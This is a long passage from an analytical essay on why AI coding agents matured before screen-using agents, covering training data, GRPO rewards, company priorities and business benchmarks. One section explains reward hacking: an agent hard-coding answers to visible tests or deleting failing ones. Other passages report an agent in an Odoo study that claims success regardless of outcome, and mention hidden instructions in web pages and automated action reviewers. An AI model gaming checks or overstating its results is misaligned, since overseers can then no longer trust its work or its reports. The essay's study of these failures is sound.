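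Researchers have therefore had to pay for recordings. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked people to carry out about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs while software logged every click and keystroke. This produced about 55 hours of video, or 20 seconds per task. The researchers then added an average of 497 words of reasoning to each step to explain the intentions behind it, which a recording doesn't capture.

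Nayak and colleagues describe the largest earlier open collection as less than 20 hours of video, which they calculate by treating its 2 million screenshots as video at 30 frames a second. This understates the collection's size, because the screenshots were sparse and could cover far more than 20 hours of work. Still, both collections are tiny compared with the public record of programming.

### Guessing the clicks from video

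People have uploaded millions of hours of tutorials and other screen recordings, but most of these videos don't come with a record of the user's clicks and keystrokes. An inverse dynamics model can infer them by comparing the screen before and after each moment. If a "K" appears in a text box, the user probably pressed the K key. Copying is harder to detect because nothing visible happens until the user pastes. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is an open version that looks at ten screenshots at a time and lists the likely clicks and keystrokes.

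*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used this approach to turn 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million steps. Training on them raised a model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3 to 15.8 percent. The relative gain was large, but the best systems at the time already scored near 70 percent. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 53,000 task recordings in a similar way and also found improvements on OSWorld.

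Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the largest attempt. The company paid contractors to label 40,000 hours of recordings, trained an inverse dynamics model on them and used it to label 11 million more hours. In early tests, training on the automatic labels produced better mouse skills than training on the contractors' labels, but worse typing, probably because the automatic labels contained errors.

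Video also takes a lot of compute to learn from. Standard Intelligence estimates that ordinary multimodal models use a million tokens on one minute of full-speed screen video, and it had to build its own compression method to fit nearly two hours into the same number of tokens. Even with perfect labels, a video shows what somebody clicked but usually not why. Most actions in the company's video collection have no spoken explanation before them.

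Code had a big advantage in pretraining, but this can't explain the timing on its own. Models had been trained on public code for years before Claude Code came out. GPT-4 Turbo had been trained on a great deal of it, yet in 2024 it fixed only 11 percent of the software issues in the SWE-agent evaluation when it used an ordinary shell.

### Eight attempts at one task

Karpathy called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way on maths and code puzzles learned to break problems into smaller steps, in a way that looks like reasoning.

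In a common version, the training system gives the model one task and lets it make several attempts from the same starting point. The model's output is partly random, so the attempts differ. A program scores each result, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The system then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The system adjusts the model to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It then repeats the process with other tasks, many thousands of times. Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

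Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Nobody has to show the model a correct fix or explain what was wrong with the six failures.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing, although the company has paid for eight attempts. The table shows how often a group of eight contains both passes and failures, assuming each attempt has the same independent chance of passing.

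| Chance that one attempt passes | Groups with both passes and failures | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |

A skill that starts with a 2 percent success rate therefore needs about six times as many attempts per useful group as one that starts at 30 percent, so an advantage from pretraining can grow. In spring 2024, GPT-4 Turbo using SWE-agent's commands fixed 18 percent of the software issues it was given, while the best model working from screenshots alone completed 5.8 percent of OSWorld's tasks. If every task had the average chance of success, about 80 percent of the groups of coding attempts would contain at least one success, compared with 38 percent of the groups of screenshot-based attempts.

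An average score can mislead because real tasks vary in difficulty. A model that scores 2 percent might have a small chance on every task, or it might always solve two tasks in a hundred and never solve the rest. In the second case, no group of attempts at the same task would include both successes and failures, so the model would learn nothing however long it trained.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

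Researchers training computer-use agents try to avoid wasted groups. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured how often their model passed each task, and they suggest dropping tasks with pass rates below 10 or above 90 percent. During training they favoured tasks with pass rates near 50 percent, so a task at 10 percent was about a quarter as likely to come up as one at 50 percent. *MintAct* (2026) describes making eight attempts per task and also favouring tasks that the model passes about half the time.

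Tasks that are too hard can be split. When the model failed a task, Lv and colleagues' system found the earliest wrong step and built easier tasks around the intermediate goals. When the model succeeded, the system chained several similar tasks into a harder one.

A Shanghai company, Qiji Zhifeng, takes another approach in its *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). It divides a long task into stages and saves the whole state of the computer when an attempt completes one, so that later attempts can start from there. If a task has three stages and the model passes each 27 percent of the time, it completes the whole task on only 2 percent of attempts. But if it can restart from the last completed stage, eight attempts at the next stage have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one pass. The company then trains the model to imitate the successful runs.

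The report also includes a real group of eight attempts. The task was to switch the email program Thunderbird to its Tags view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program. Five attempts passed and three failed, so the formula above would give each pass an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29.

One of the failed attempts began with the same five actions as a successful one, but then hid the entire bar containing the button, while the successful attempt hid only the button. The method gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so the successful attempt made the five shared actions more likely and the failed one made them less likely. Over many groups these effects tend to cancel out, leaving the effect on the choice that made the difference. This works, but it takes many attempts to teach the model something fairly small.

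### The argument that what can be checked gets automated first

Karpathy draws a general prediction from this, arguing that ordinary programming automates what people can specify, while machine learning "easily automates what you can verify" (quoted in *The verifiability gradient*). Willison (2025) quotes his three conditions for an AI to be able to practise a task. The environment must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

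The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. Others are the reverse, since checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. His law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

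- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
- The score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, checking a thousand attempts takes almost no effort. Programmers already wrote tests to protect their own projects, so code came with explanations and many of the tests needed to check it.

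Wei's strongest claim is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because progress on tasks without a reliable score would be hard to see.

Karpathy later qualified this in a 2026 talk, saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", according to the write-up *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. A model does well on the tasks that a company included in its training and may struggle elsewhere. Even if a task can be checked, and a company could therefore train a model on it, the company may choose not to.

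### Desktop tasks can be checked too

Computer use is a good test of the argument that coding came first because programs can check code, since programs can also check a great deal of desktop work. OSWorld showed this in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out. Its tasks start from a saved copy of the whole computer, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, and its scripts score the result, so the tasks are resettable and rewardable in Karpathy's sense.

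Desktop work did much worse on the remaining condition, efficiency. According to Lv and colleagues, researchers can easily get checks for maths and code, whereas a GUI task begins as a running program and an instruction, with nothing built in to score the outcome. *OSReward* (2026) adds that people had been writing desktop checks by hand, one per task, and that many real tasks have no checkable outcome at all.

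Running the attempts also takes a lot of computing, because each one needs its own virtual computer and the model has to process a stream of screenshots. The smallest NorthCUA model took an average of about ten minutes on website tasks it could already solve, so a group of eight attempts would use about 80 minutes of computer time. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* also found that the processed screenshots in a typical batch from one desktop training run took up 111 gigabytes before compression and 2.7 afterwards.

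*ComputerRL* (2025), an early large effort, ran thousands of virtual desktops in parallel and named inefficient environments and unstable training as the main obstacles. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) described a system with nearly 100,000 virtual processors that could run tens of thousands of desktops at once. A small coding exercise needs only a folder, a command line and some tests. Long coding tasks can also be slow to run, so the difference is one of degree.

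### What happened when researchers built the environments

Lv and colleagues used language models to write tasks and checks automatically. One model proposes a task and a script to score it. A second looks for unclear instructions and faulty logic, and a third tries the task on a virtual computer to check that it is possible and that the script scores it correctly. With more than 100 workers running in parallel, the system produced over 24,000 checkable tasks, and nearly 3,000 good enough for reinforcement learning. *OpenComputer* also generates tasks with automatic checks for 33 desktop programs.

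The scores rose quickly. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scores 41.8 percent on OSWorld-Verified. The version trained by Lv and colleagues scores 68.7 percent, and the smallest NorthCUA model, also built on Qwen3.5-9B, scores 78.9 percent. Because both started from the same model, most of the improvement should come from the extra training.

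But only part of that gain came from reinforcement learning. NorthCUA's makers published scores after each stage, for models of three sizes.

| OSWorld-Verified score | 9 billion parameters | 35 billion | 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 model | 41.8% | 54.5% | 62.2% |
| After broad training on screens and recorded tasks | 68.7% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| After imitating long, checked runs | 76.1% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
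| After reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 85.3% | 88.6% |

Broad training added 14 to 27 points, and imitating about 3,000 successful runs then added 7 to 15. Reinforcement learning on about 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks came last and added only 2 to 3. This order exaggerates the difference, since the last stage had the least room for improvement. The original models' scores may also come from a different set-up.

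Automatic checks mattered in the imitation stage too. An agent attempted the tasks, a program checked the results, and the company kept good runs that passed. So a desktop environment with a reliable check produces both rewards and the data that pretraining lacked, which is a record of actions linked to a goal and a confirmed result. With enough of these environments, researchers could partly make up for the lack of recorded office work.

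The results fit a weaker version of the verification argument, in which coding came first because code was easier to check than screen work. Many checks for code already existed and took few resources to run, while somebody had to build the equivalent for desktops. The results count against the strict version, in which screen work can't be checked.

Progress in coding probably also made the desktop environments cheaper to build, because the scripts that check desktop tasks are code, and language models now write many of them. In 2023, no model could have produced 24,000 working tasks, so coding may have had to improve before this kind of screen training could grow. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent can also use its existing programming skills when it controls the screen by writing programs.

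It's less clear how far the training carries over to other tasks. Some of the practice closely resembles the test, such as the training environment *MintAct* describes, which is based on OSWorld itself. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report*'s comparison, a specialised screen model, UI-Venus-2-27B, scores 80.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified but fully completes only 2.8 percent of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Another, MAI-Gym-9B, scores 76.2 percent on the first and 3.7 percent on the second.

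The largest NorthCUA model does much better, completing 30.6 percent of the longer tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 completes 41.7 percent. But a model can score high on short, familiar tasks without being able to finish a long one.

These open projects show that practice on tasks with verifiable results can improve screen skills a lot. Large public efforts of this kind came only after coding agents had started to spread. The projects can't show exactly why the leading companies' agents improved, because those companies publish much less about their training.

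### Why conversation is harder to score

Spoken conversation meets far fewer of Wei's conditions. If a caller is upset about a cancelled flight, one listener might think the assistant should sympathise first, while another might want it to go straight to the alternatives. A person judging the call also has to listen to it, so checking a five-minute conversation takes about five minutes. And although a training system can restore a virtual desktop exactly, it can't return a human caller to an earlier state, so it needs a simulated caller, which may not interrupt, hesitate or change its mind as a person would.

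Some of a voice assistant's skills are easy to check. A program can compare a transcript with the correct words, or mark a spoken answer against a known solution, as Big Bench Audio does. It's much harder to write a program that checks whether the assistant waited long enough during a pause or sounded impatient. Another model can judge these things, but its scores will be noisier than a test result.

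Typed conversation has many of the same problems as spoken conversation, so they help explain why coding improved faster than both, but not why GPT-4o reasoned worse aloud than in writing. A company could let a model practise fixing bugs without a person watching, but it needed people, or imperfect substitutes for them, to judge how well the model talked.

### Passing the check without doing the task

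A verifiable reward measures only whether the output passes a check. If a coding agent can see the tests, it can write a program that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. If it can edit the tests, it can delete any that fail. Researchers call this reward hacking. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

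The Thunderbird task shows how easily a weak check could reward the wrong behavior. Its script checked the setting for the specific button. If it had checked only whether the button was still visible, an agent could have passed by hiding the whole bar, and training would have made that shortcut more likely.

A single false pass can be especially harmful on tasks the model almost never solves. Suppose all eight attempts fail but the check wrongly passes one. The mean is then 0.125, and the false pass gets an advantage of +2.65, more than the +1.73 for each real success in the earlier example.

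Such mistakes do happen. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which a checking agent inspected the computer directly instead of just looking at screenshots. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts on OSWorld-Verified tasks from 84.7 to 92.9 percent, but about one verdict in 14 was still wrong.

Better checks reduce the problem but take more work. NorthCUA's makers test each new check on prepared results, including some that should fail, such as one with a missing file or a change to a record the agent should have left alone. They also hide some of the checker's details from the agent doing the task. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still lists verification with incomplete feedback as an open problem, even for agents that work through code. A program can pass every test but still solve the wrong problem or be hard to maintain.

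## What part did companies, users and platform owners play?

In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, attributed much of the weakness of computer use to AI companies' decisions about which tasks their models practise. If he was right, screen agents should have improved quickly once companies gave them more attention.

### What two Anthropic researchers said

Three months after the first release of Claude Code, Douglas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding agents were about as good as he had expected a year earlier. He said computer use was a little worse than he had expected, but called this a "temporary lapse".

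Patel asked why computer use's lag behind coding should be temporary. He said researchers had trained a language model on two trillion tokens in 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT, and the clumsy computer-use demonstrations of 2025 might be just as early. Douglas replied that he saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, since models could already see a screen, locate things in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The only difference he named was that computer use was slightly harder to turn into practice tasks with feedback.

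He then said AI companies were badly short of people. In his account, every part of the process was the best that a rushed and fast-growing company could manage, not the work of a thousand engineers perfecting computer use, as outsiders might imagine. Coding was extremely valuable and "somewhat more tractable", so the next available person went to coding. He also thought a model became much more valuable as it came close to mastering a field, which is a reason to finish one field before starting the next.

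His other reason was that researchers like to work on tests they find impressive, such as the AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students. He said they would respect a model that beat them at the AIME but wouldn't much care if it built a better Excel model than they could.

This explanation is partly technical. If a company chooses coding because models learn it faster, that choice results from how training works, and only the value of coding and the researchers' tastes are separate causes. Douglas was well placed to know who was working on what, but he also had a reason to prefer this account, because his employer sold computer use and a shortage of staff sounds easier to fix than a gap in the science. Outsiders can't check it because the companies don't publish how many people or how much training they devote to each skill.

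### Where the money and computing power went

Companies' products, prices and closures are easier to check than their staffing. In August 2025 the writer Om Malik (2025) wrote that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $4 billion and that Claude Code was one of the keys to its growth. Anthropic also sold its models to Cursor and other coding tools, so it had an obvious reason to keep making the models better at coding.

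That revenue came after the product, so it can't explain why Anthropic built a coding agent. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code" three years earlier. Boris Cherny has said that Anthropic had long known its products should involve coding. That can still be true, but the plan was probably more recent than his statement suggests.

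AI companies also wanted coding agents for their own research. Bricken mentioned that he had five projects he wanted people to work on and was mentoring only one, and that Claude Code was making his colleagues more productive. The staff shortage that held back computer use was therefore also a reason to build coding agents. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described using AI to speed up OpenAI's own development, and a planned system that would take over more of a research scientist's work. These statements show that the companies had this motive, but not that it decided what either company built in 2024.

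OpenAI made the clearest decision about resources in March 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, told employees that it was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The following week, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had used a significant amount of computing power when all the leading companies were short of it. OpenAI also had other motives, since Sora had drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

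Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that could solve hard problems. The Sora models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. OpenAI therefore cut video generation but kept speech and image generation, which shared the GPT technology, and continued working on models that listen and look at screens. According to CNN, the Sora researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

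OpenAI's decision also came too late to explain why coding agents were first. Claude Code was already a large business by then, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described OpenAI's change of course as a response to the enthusiasm for Anthropic's coding tools. He listed OpenAI's other efforts from the previous year, including two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a hardware device and advertising. Despite this attention to consumer products, its coding agent became the centre of its plans. OpenAI seems to have followed its users, or its competitor's users.

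Brockman's account also differs from Douglas's on what coding needed. He said OpenAI had excellent results in programming competitions but had neglected the "last mile of usability". Its models had had little exposure to the messy code at real companies. It was mid-2025 before OpenAI gave a team the job of finding those gaps and building training environments that included things like interruptions. By April 2026, he thought OpenAI had caught up.

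If that's right, the researchers' love of hard contests explains why models won them, but not why coding agents became useful, because OpenAI had the contest results and was still behind. Brockman's timetable also makes one of Douglas's estimates look optimistic. When Patel asked about an agent that could click through tax software and search the user's email, Douglas said one person-month would solve it. OpenAI needed a team and most of a year for comparable work on code, even though code had a large head start.

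OpenAI was also interested in AI that could use a screen. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman traced the idea of an AI trained on pixels, keyboard and mouse to November 2015, before the company had properly started. OpenAI released Universe a year later, and in 2025 it released Operator before Codex. It may still have spent far less on training models to click than on training them to code.

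### Programmers as customers

Amodei explained the growth of coding differently. In August 2025 he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that people who write code are "socially and technically adjacent" to people who develop AI, so new tools reach them very quickly. They are also used to trying new technology. In a remark Malik quotes from the same conversation, he called this the biggest cause of the growth in code. He thought banks and insurers could get billions of dollars of value from AI even if the models stopped improving, but a company with 100,000 employees takes a long time to change how it works.

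This view is convenient for anyone who sells AI, because it implies that the other industries will eventually buy it. There is some independent reason to believe it, though the best numbers also come from Anthropic. In an early analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic estimated that 33 percent of conversations were for startups and only 13 percent for large enterprises. Programmers at banks and startups use much the same languages and version control, so differences in their skills are unlikely to explain the gap, but security reviews and purchasing rules easily could.

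Early adopters' enthusiasm helps explain how fast coding agents spread, but it doesn't explain well why browser agents didn't spread too. Software engineers were also the largest occupational group among users of Comet's browser agent, and ChatGPT Agent was popular at its launch. Early adopters had both kinds of agent to choose from in 2025, and they kept using the coding agents.

Coding agents may have had an advantage because the people building them also used them. Cherny said he first built Claude Code for himself, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in spring 2026. Brockman said much the same about Codex, and admitted that this had made him think of it as a tool only for coders. Anthropic developers who ran into a problem with Claude Code could often fix it the same day, but the company's accountants can't rewrite the harness when it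 mishandles an invoice.

Programmers also led partly because they could install and repair coding agents, whatever they used them for. Brockman conceded in April 2026 that the Codex app was hard for non-engineers to use, because setting it up produced errors that only a developer would recognise.

Many people who weren't programmers also managed to use coding agents. Fortune (2026) reported in January that users with no programming background had used Claude Code for everyday jobs, including monitoring tomato plants. The guests at its first birthday party included a Belgian cardiologist who had built an app for patients and a California lawyer who had automated building-permit approvals. Party guests are not typical users, but these cases show that programmers weren't the only people who had a use for Claude Code.

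#### Judging the work

Programmers also have an advantage because they can tell when an agent is going wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. This kind of supervision only works if the user can recognise a mistake. Mistakes were also usually recoverable, since only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in the study appeared irreversible.

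In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. Improvements to the harness or users bringing bigger jobs could also produce a smooth rise. But if Anthropic is right, lack of trust limited how much independence even programmers gave the agent, though they had tests, version control and years of practice at reviewing code. It probably limited other users more.

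The same study found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made by agents through Anthropic's public API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a gloomy view of this figure. Slightly more than half of the calls were for other things, although those were spread thinly over many fields. Counting tool calls also favours coding, because one bug fix might take a hundred calls and a customer's refund might take five. Anthropic was best known for coding, so its customers are not a fair sample of everyone building agents.

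#### Who paid

A $200 monthly subscription to a coding agent is small compared with an engineer's salary, so an employer can easily justify it if the tool works at all. Someone who wants help booking a holiday has less reason to pay, because the assistant would save them only about an hour of free time.

Companies also subsidized their heaviest users. The Wall Street Journal article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were charging less than the models cost to run, and that some $200 plans included about $1,000 worth of tokens. Sigrid Jin, a startup employee in Seoul, used 25 billion Claude Code tokens in 2025. Anthropic executives invited him and other heavy users to dinner and asked how to make the agents more reliable.

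The companies had therefore paid for some of the early adoption, but they can't have paid for all of it. Cursor gave its customers much less generous limits, and its annualised revenue still doubled in three months to more than $2 billion.

### What put people off assistants that watch and click

Bricken said nobody had automated their taxes because they come once a year, so it's easier to get them over with than to set up a system. Connecting an agent to the right accounts might take two hours, and the agent might then save an hour each time. Someone with a daily task would get the two hours back in two days, while someone with an annual task would wait two years. Many of the errands in the assistant demonstrations, such as planning a trip, are closer to annual than daily, whereas a programmer fixes bugs every day, in a folder that is already set up.

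Spoken assistants probably are held back in offices, because colleagues can hear the requests and may not want to. But ChatGPT's large voice audience suggests that this hasn't stopped people from talking to AI in general. It also can't explain the failure of ChatGPT Agent, whose users could type.

Slowness was a more serious problem for agents that click, but it was mostly technical and is shrinking. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, together with changes to the Codex harness, completed tasks on Mind2Web, a web benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as the previous version.

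#### Privacy

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save a screenshot every few seconds so people could search for anything they had seen on their computer. Security researchers soon showed that other programs on the same machine could read the stored text, which might include private messages or bank details. Microsoft encrypted the data, made the feature optional and delayed its wide release until April 2025.

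Microsoft's Recall, which wasn't an agent, kept its screenshots on the user's own computer, yet it caused much more of an outcry than Claude Code, which sends the files it reads to Anthropic's servers. One likely reason is that the user of a coding agent chooses a folder and a job, while a program that records the screen captures whatever appears there, including messages from people who never agreed to it. Another is that Microsoft planned to put Recall on computers that people had bought for other reasons, whereas Claude Code's users choose to install it.

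Privacy worries also didn't stop people from installing OpenClaw and giving it access to their email. These worries seem to be a good explanation for why large companies launched screen-watching products cautiously, but they are a weaker explanation for why people who tried a browser agent stopped using it.

#### Wrong purchases and hidden instructions

Cherny caught Cowork's $5,000-a-night hotel booking in time. Someone who noticed such a booking a week later might have lost the money, which version control can't restore. On the day OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it also said its shopping features would shift from handling purchases towards helping people browse products. Axios lists this among several retreats from consumer products and doesn't mention mistaken orders, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI made the change for fear of them.

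Hidden instructions in web pages are another risk for browser agents. Brockman compared the problem to phishing, which also fools people, and said OpenAI had invested heavily in defences. A coding agent that stays inside its user's project reads less text written by strangers than a browser agent, but it has the same weakness when it opens a web page or installs other people's software.

OpenAI tested agents on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, measuring harmful mistakes in general and not only those caused by planted instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22.0 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 2.4 percent. Adding an automatic reviewer that checks the agent's actions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate to 4.3 percent. A company could therefore get most of the improvement by building a reviewer, without a better model. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5 percent of the time without a reviewer,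 down from 18.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.

These rates come from tasks designed to be difficult, so everyday use should be safer. But someone who asks an agent to handle their bank accounts would want to know which of their tasks resemble the difficult ones.

#### Permission from Apple, Google and Amazon

People can run Claude Code on a laptop without anyone's permission because it uses the access that Windows, macOS and Linux have always given to command-line programs. But an ordinary iPhone app can't press buttons in other apps, so only Apple can offer an assistant that works across all of them. On Android, Google decides which apps in its store may use the permissions that would allow such an assistant.

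Website owners can also object to agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop on Amazon for users. It accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as a person browsing. Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so it has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents away from its customers.

At work, agents also need the employer's permission. Brockman said company logins, audit trails and monitoring still needed to be built. GPT-6 Astra was off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it.

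Platform control can explain why a startup couldn't build the phone assistant shown in the 2024 demonstrations, but not why Apple didn't. Apple had complete control of the iPhone and still delivered its new Siri two years late. Google owned Android, Chrome and Gmail and had no widely used agent in 2025 either. Operator and ChatGPT Agent ran in browsers that OpenAI controlled and could open most of the web. The companies with the most access had no visible lead, which suggests that lack of access was not the main obstacle.

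### Did computer use improve once companies invested?

In February 2026 Anthropic bought Vercept, a startup whose founders had spent years working on how AI can see and use ordinary software. Anthropic said in the announcement that its Sonnet models had risen from under 15 percent on OSWorld in late 2024 to 72.5 percent. Nearly all of that rise came before the purchase, so Anthropic must have been working on computer use for some time, but outsiders can't tell when its attention shifted.

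By September OpenAI was presenting computer use as the main advance in GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Brockman, told Stratechery that computer use had "crossed the threshold". He said that for the previous two years an AI could use a program only if the program had an API and somebody had written a connector for it. He overstated the limit, because Operator and its successors could click on things, but his claim shows how little he had relied on them.

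Some users agreed with him. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, concluded from his own trials of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 that computer use was mostly solved. Furze, a consultant who works on AI in education, had predicted in October 2024 that Anthropic's first version of computer use would be the field's next ChatGPT moment. That prediction was at least two years early, so his enthusiasm calls for slight caution.

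Progress this fast supports Douglas's claim that nothing fundamental was missing. The open training projects also support it, because they made large gains with more practice and no new kind of model. The evidence is weaker that companies could have made the same progress earlier by assigning more people, because those projects needed language models that could already write good practice tasks. OpenAI invested early in screen control with Universe, but this produced no useful assistant.

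Companies kept working on code while they improved computer use, which may be why the gap in task length between the two hardly seems to have narrowed. No company moved most of its effort from code to computer use, so there has been no fair test of whether coding agents came first because companies gave them more attention.

Douglas also told Patel that by May 2026 an agent would "totally" be able to apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, and that booking flights would be solved. Cherny's eight flights suggest that Douglas was about right on travel, at least for a user who checks the result. His prediction that agents would reliably handle receipts for company expense reports by the end of 2026 looks too optimistic for the messier cases. In the autumn, the best published system still failed more than half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which include a complicated expense claim, although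 newer models have come out since.

Patel proposed personal taxes as a test of computer use, in which an agent would search through email and an Amazon account. Douglas expected an agent to be able to click through TurboTax but wouldn't promise a result that people could trust. About seven months later, Claude Code correctly drafted the Transformer journalist's tax filing, but it worked mainly from files.

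## Can coding agents do work that is not software?

Shakeel Hashim, the journalist whose tax filing Claude Code drafted, argued in Transformer that if a job can be done digitally, there is a very good chance Claude Code can do it, even if it isn't a coding task. Booking tickets, processing invoices and analysing spreadsheets all happen in software, and an agent that writes code can operate software.

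His evidence was two weeks of his own use. Claude Code built tools that he expected would save his newsroom about half a day of work a week, and it planned a holiday using hundreds of restaurant recommendations from an influencer's Instagram highlights. He compared it to "someone smart on their first day of work", but was willing to bet that it could do significant parts of his readers' jobs.

Willison calls Claude Code a general agent and thinks code and terminal commands cover almost any computer task, "provided you know what you're doing". That condition excludes most office workers, who, unlike programmers, can't guess which jobs a script will handle or read the script afterwards. Willison also quotes Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who said his team had realised that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a common program for typing commands).

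Both arguments are mainly about what an agent can access, but an agent with full access to a company's accounts could still order from the wrong supplier.

### Running a company from the command line

Ivanov and colleagues tested almost exactly the set-up Zhang described. They created a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to keep sales, stock, purchasing and staff records in one place. The agent got bash, a database login, a folder for temporary files and short examples of five kinds of record. It had no full manual, so it had to work out the rest by querying the system.

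Each of the 20 scenarios combined a business request with a rulebook. In one scenario, two customers want ergonomic chairs. The first needs 40 within seven days and has $12,000 to spend, and the second needs 30 within ten days and has $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25 percent. Neither customer can pay more than $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company at most $225. The agent has to decide which customer gets the existing stock, how many chairs to make and where to buy the parts, while keeping costs as low as possible.

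Afterwards a program compared the database with the correct result. It checked whether the plan met the constraints, followed the rulebook and was the best available, and whether the new records linked to each other properly.

On the ten easy scenarios, which included creating a sales order and choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent scored above 80 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence for Hashim's view, because the agent did the work without the purpose-built connection that companies usually need to automate it. The researchers then raised the difficulty to five or more decisions under five or more constraints. At first the agent's plans worked but cost more than necessary, and on the hardest scenarios they no longer met the constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good or better, but it made more mistakes when calling Odoo's API and scored lower overall.

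People would also have struggled with many of the harder scenarios without a computer to do the calculations. But some of the agent's mistakes had little to do with calculation.

One rulebook required the agent to order only from American suppliers. The agent understood the rule but wrote code that didn't enforce it. Odoo has a field for each supplier's country, yet the agent's script searched company names for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" instead. It would have accepted a German firm called Northern Components and rejected Miller & Sons of Ohio.

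In another scenario, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, searched the database for a fridge, found none and treated the boards as already thrown away. The boards were in the warehouse with all the others. The code did what the agent intended but relied on a fact the agent had invented.

The agent also ignored some rules completely. A holiday policy required consecutive days off, but the agent split them up. In purchasing tasks, it looked up the rules on margins and delivery times correctly, then made plans that broke them.

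The fourth failure was overconfidence. The agent reported success almost regardless of the result. Odoo rejects an order with a missing field but accepts a well-formed order from the wrong supplier. Ivanov and colleagues think training makes the overconfidence worse. Coding practice rewards models when scripts run and tests pass, so the models may learn to treat running code as a finished job. That explanation fits the pattern of errors, but the study didn't test it.

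Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, so their scores are out of date. AutomationBench, from the workflow software company Zapier, is a newer test with a similar design. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR, using 47 business tools. A program checks the final state of the records, as in the Odoo study. In the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4 percent, up from 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Agents are improving quickly at this kind of work, but a business that used one for these workflows would still have to find the failures.

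### Freelance work that a client would accept

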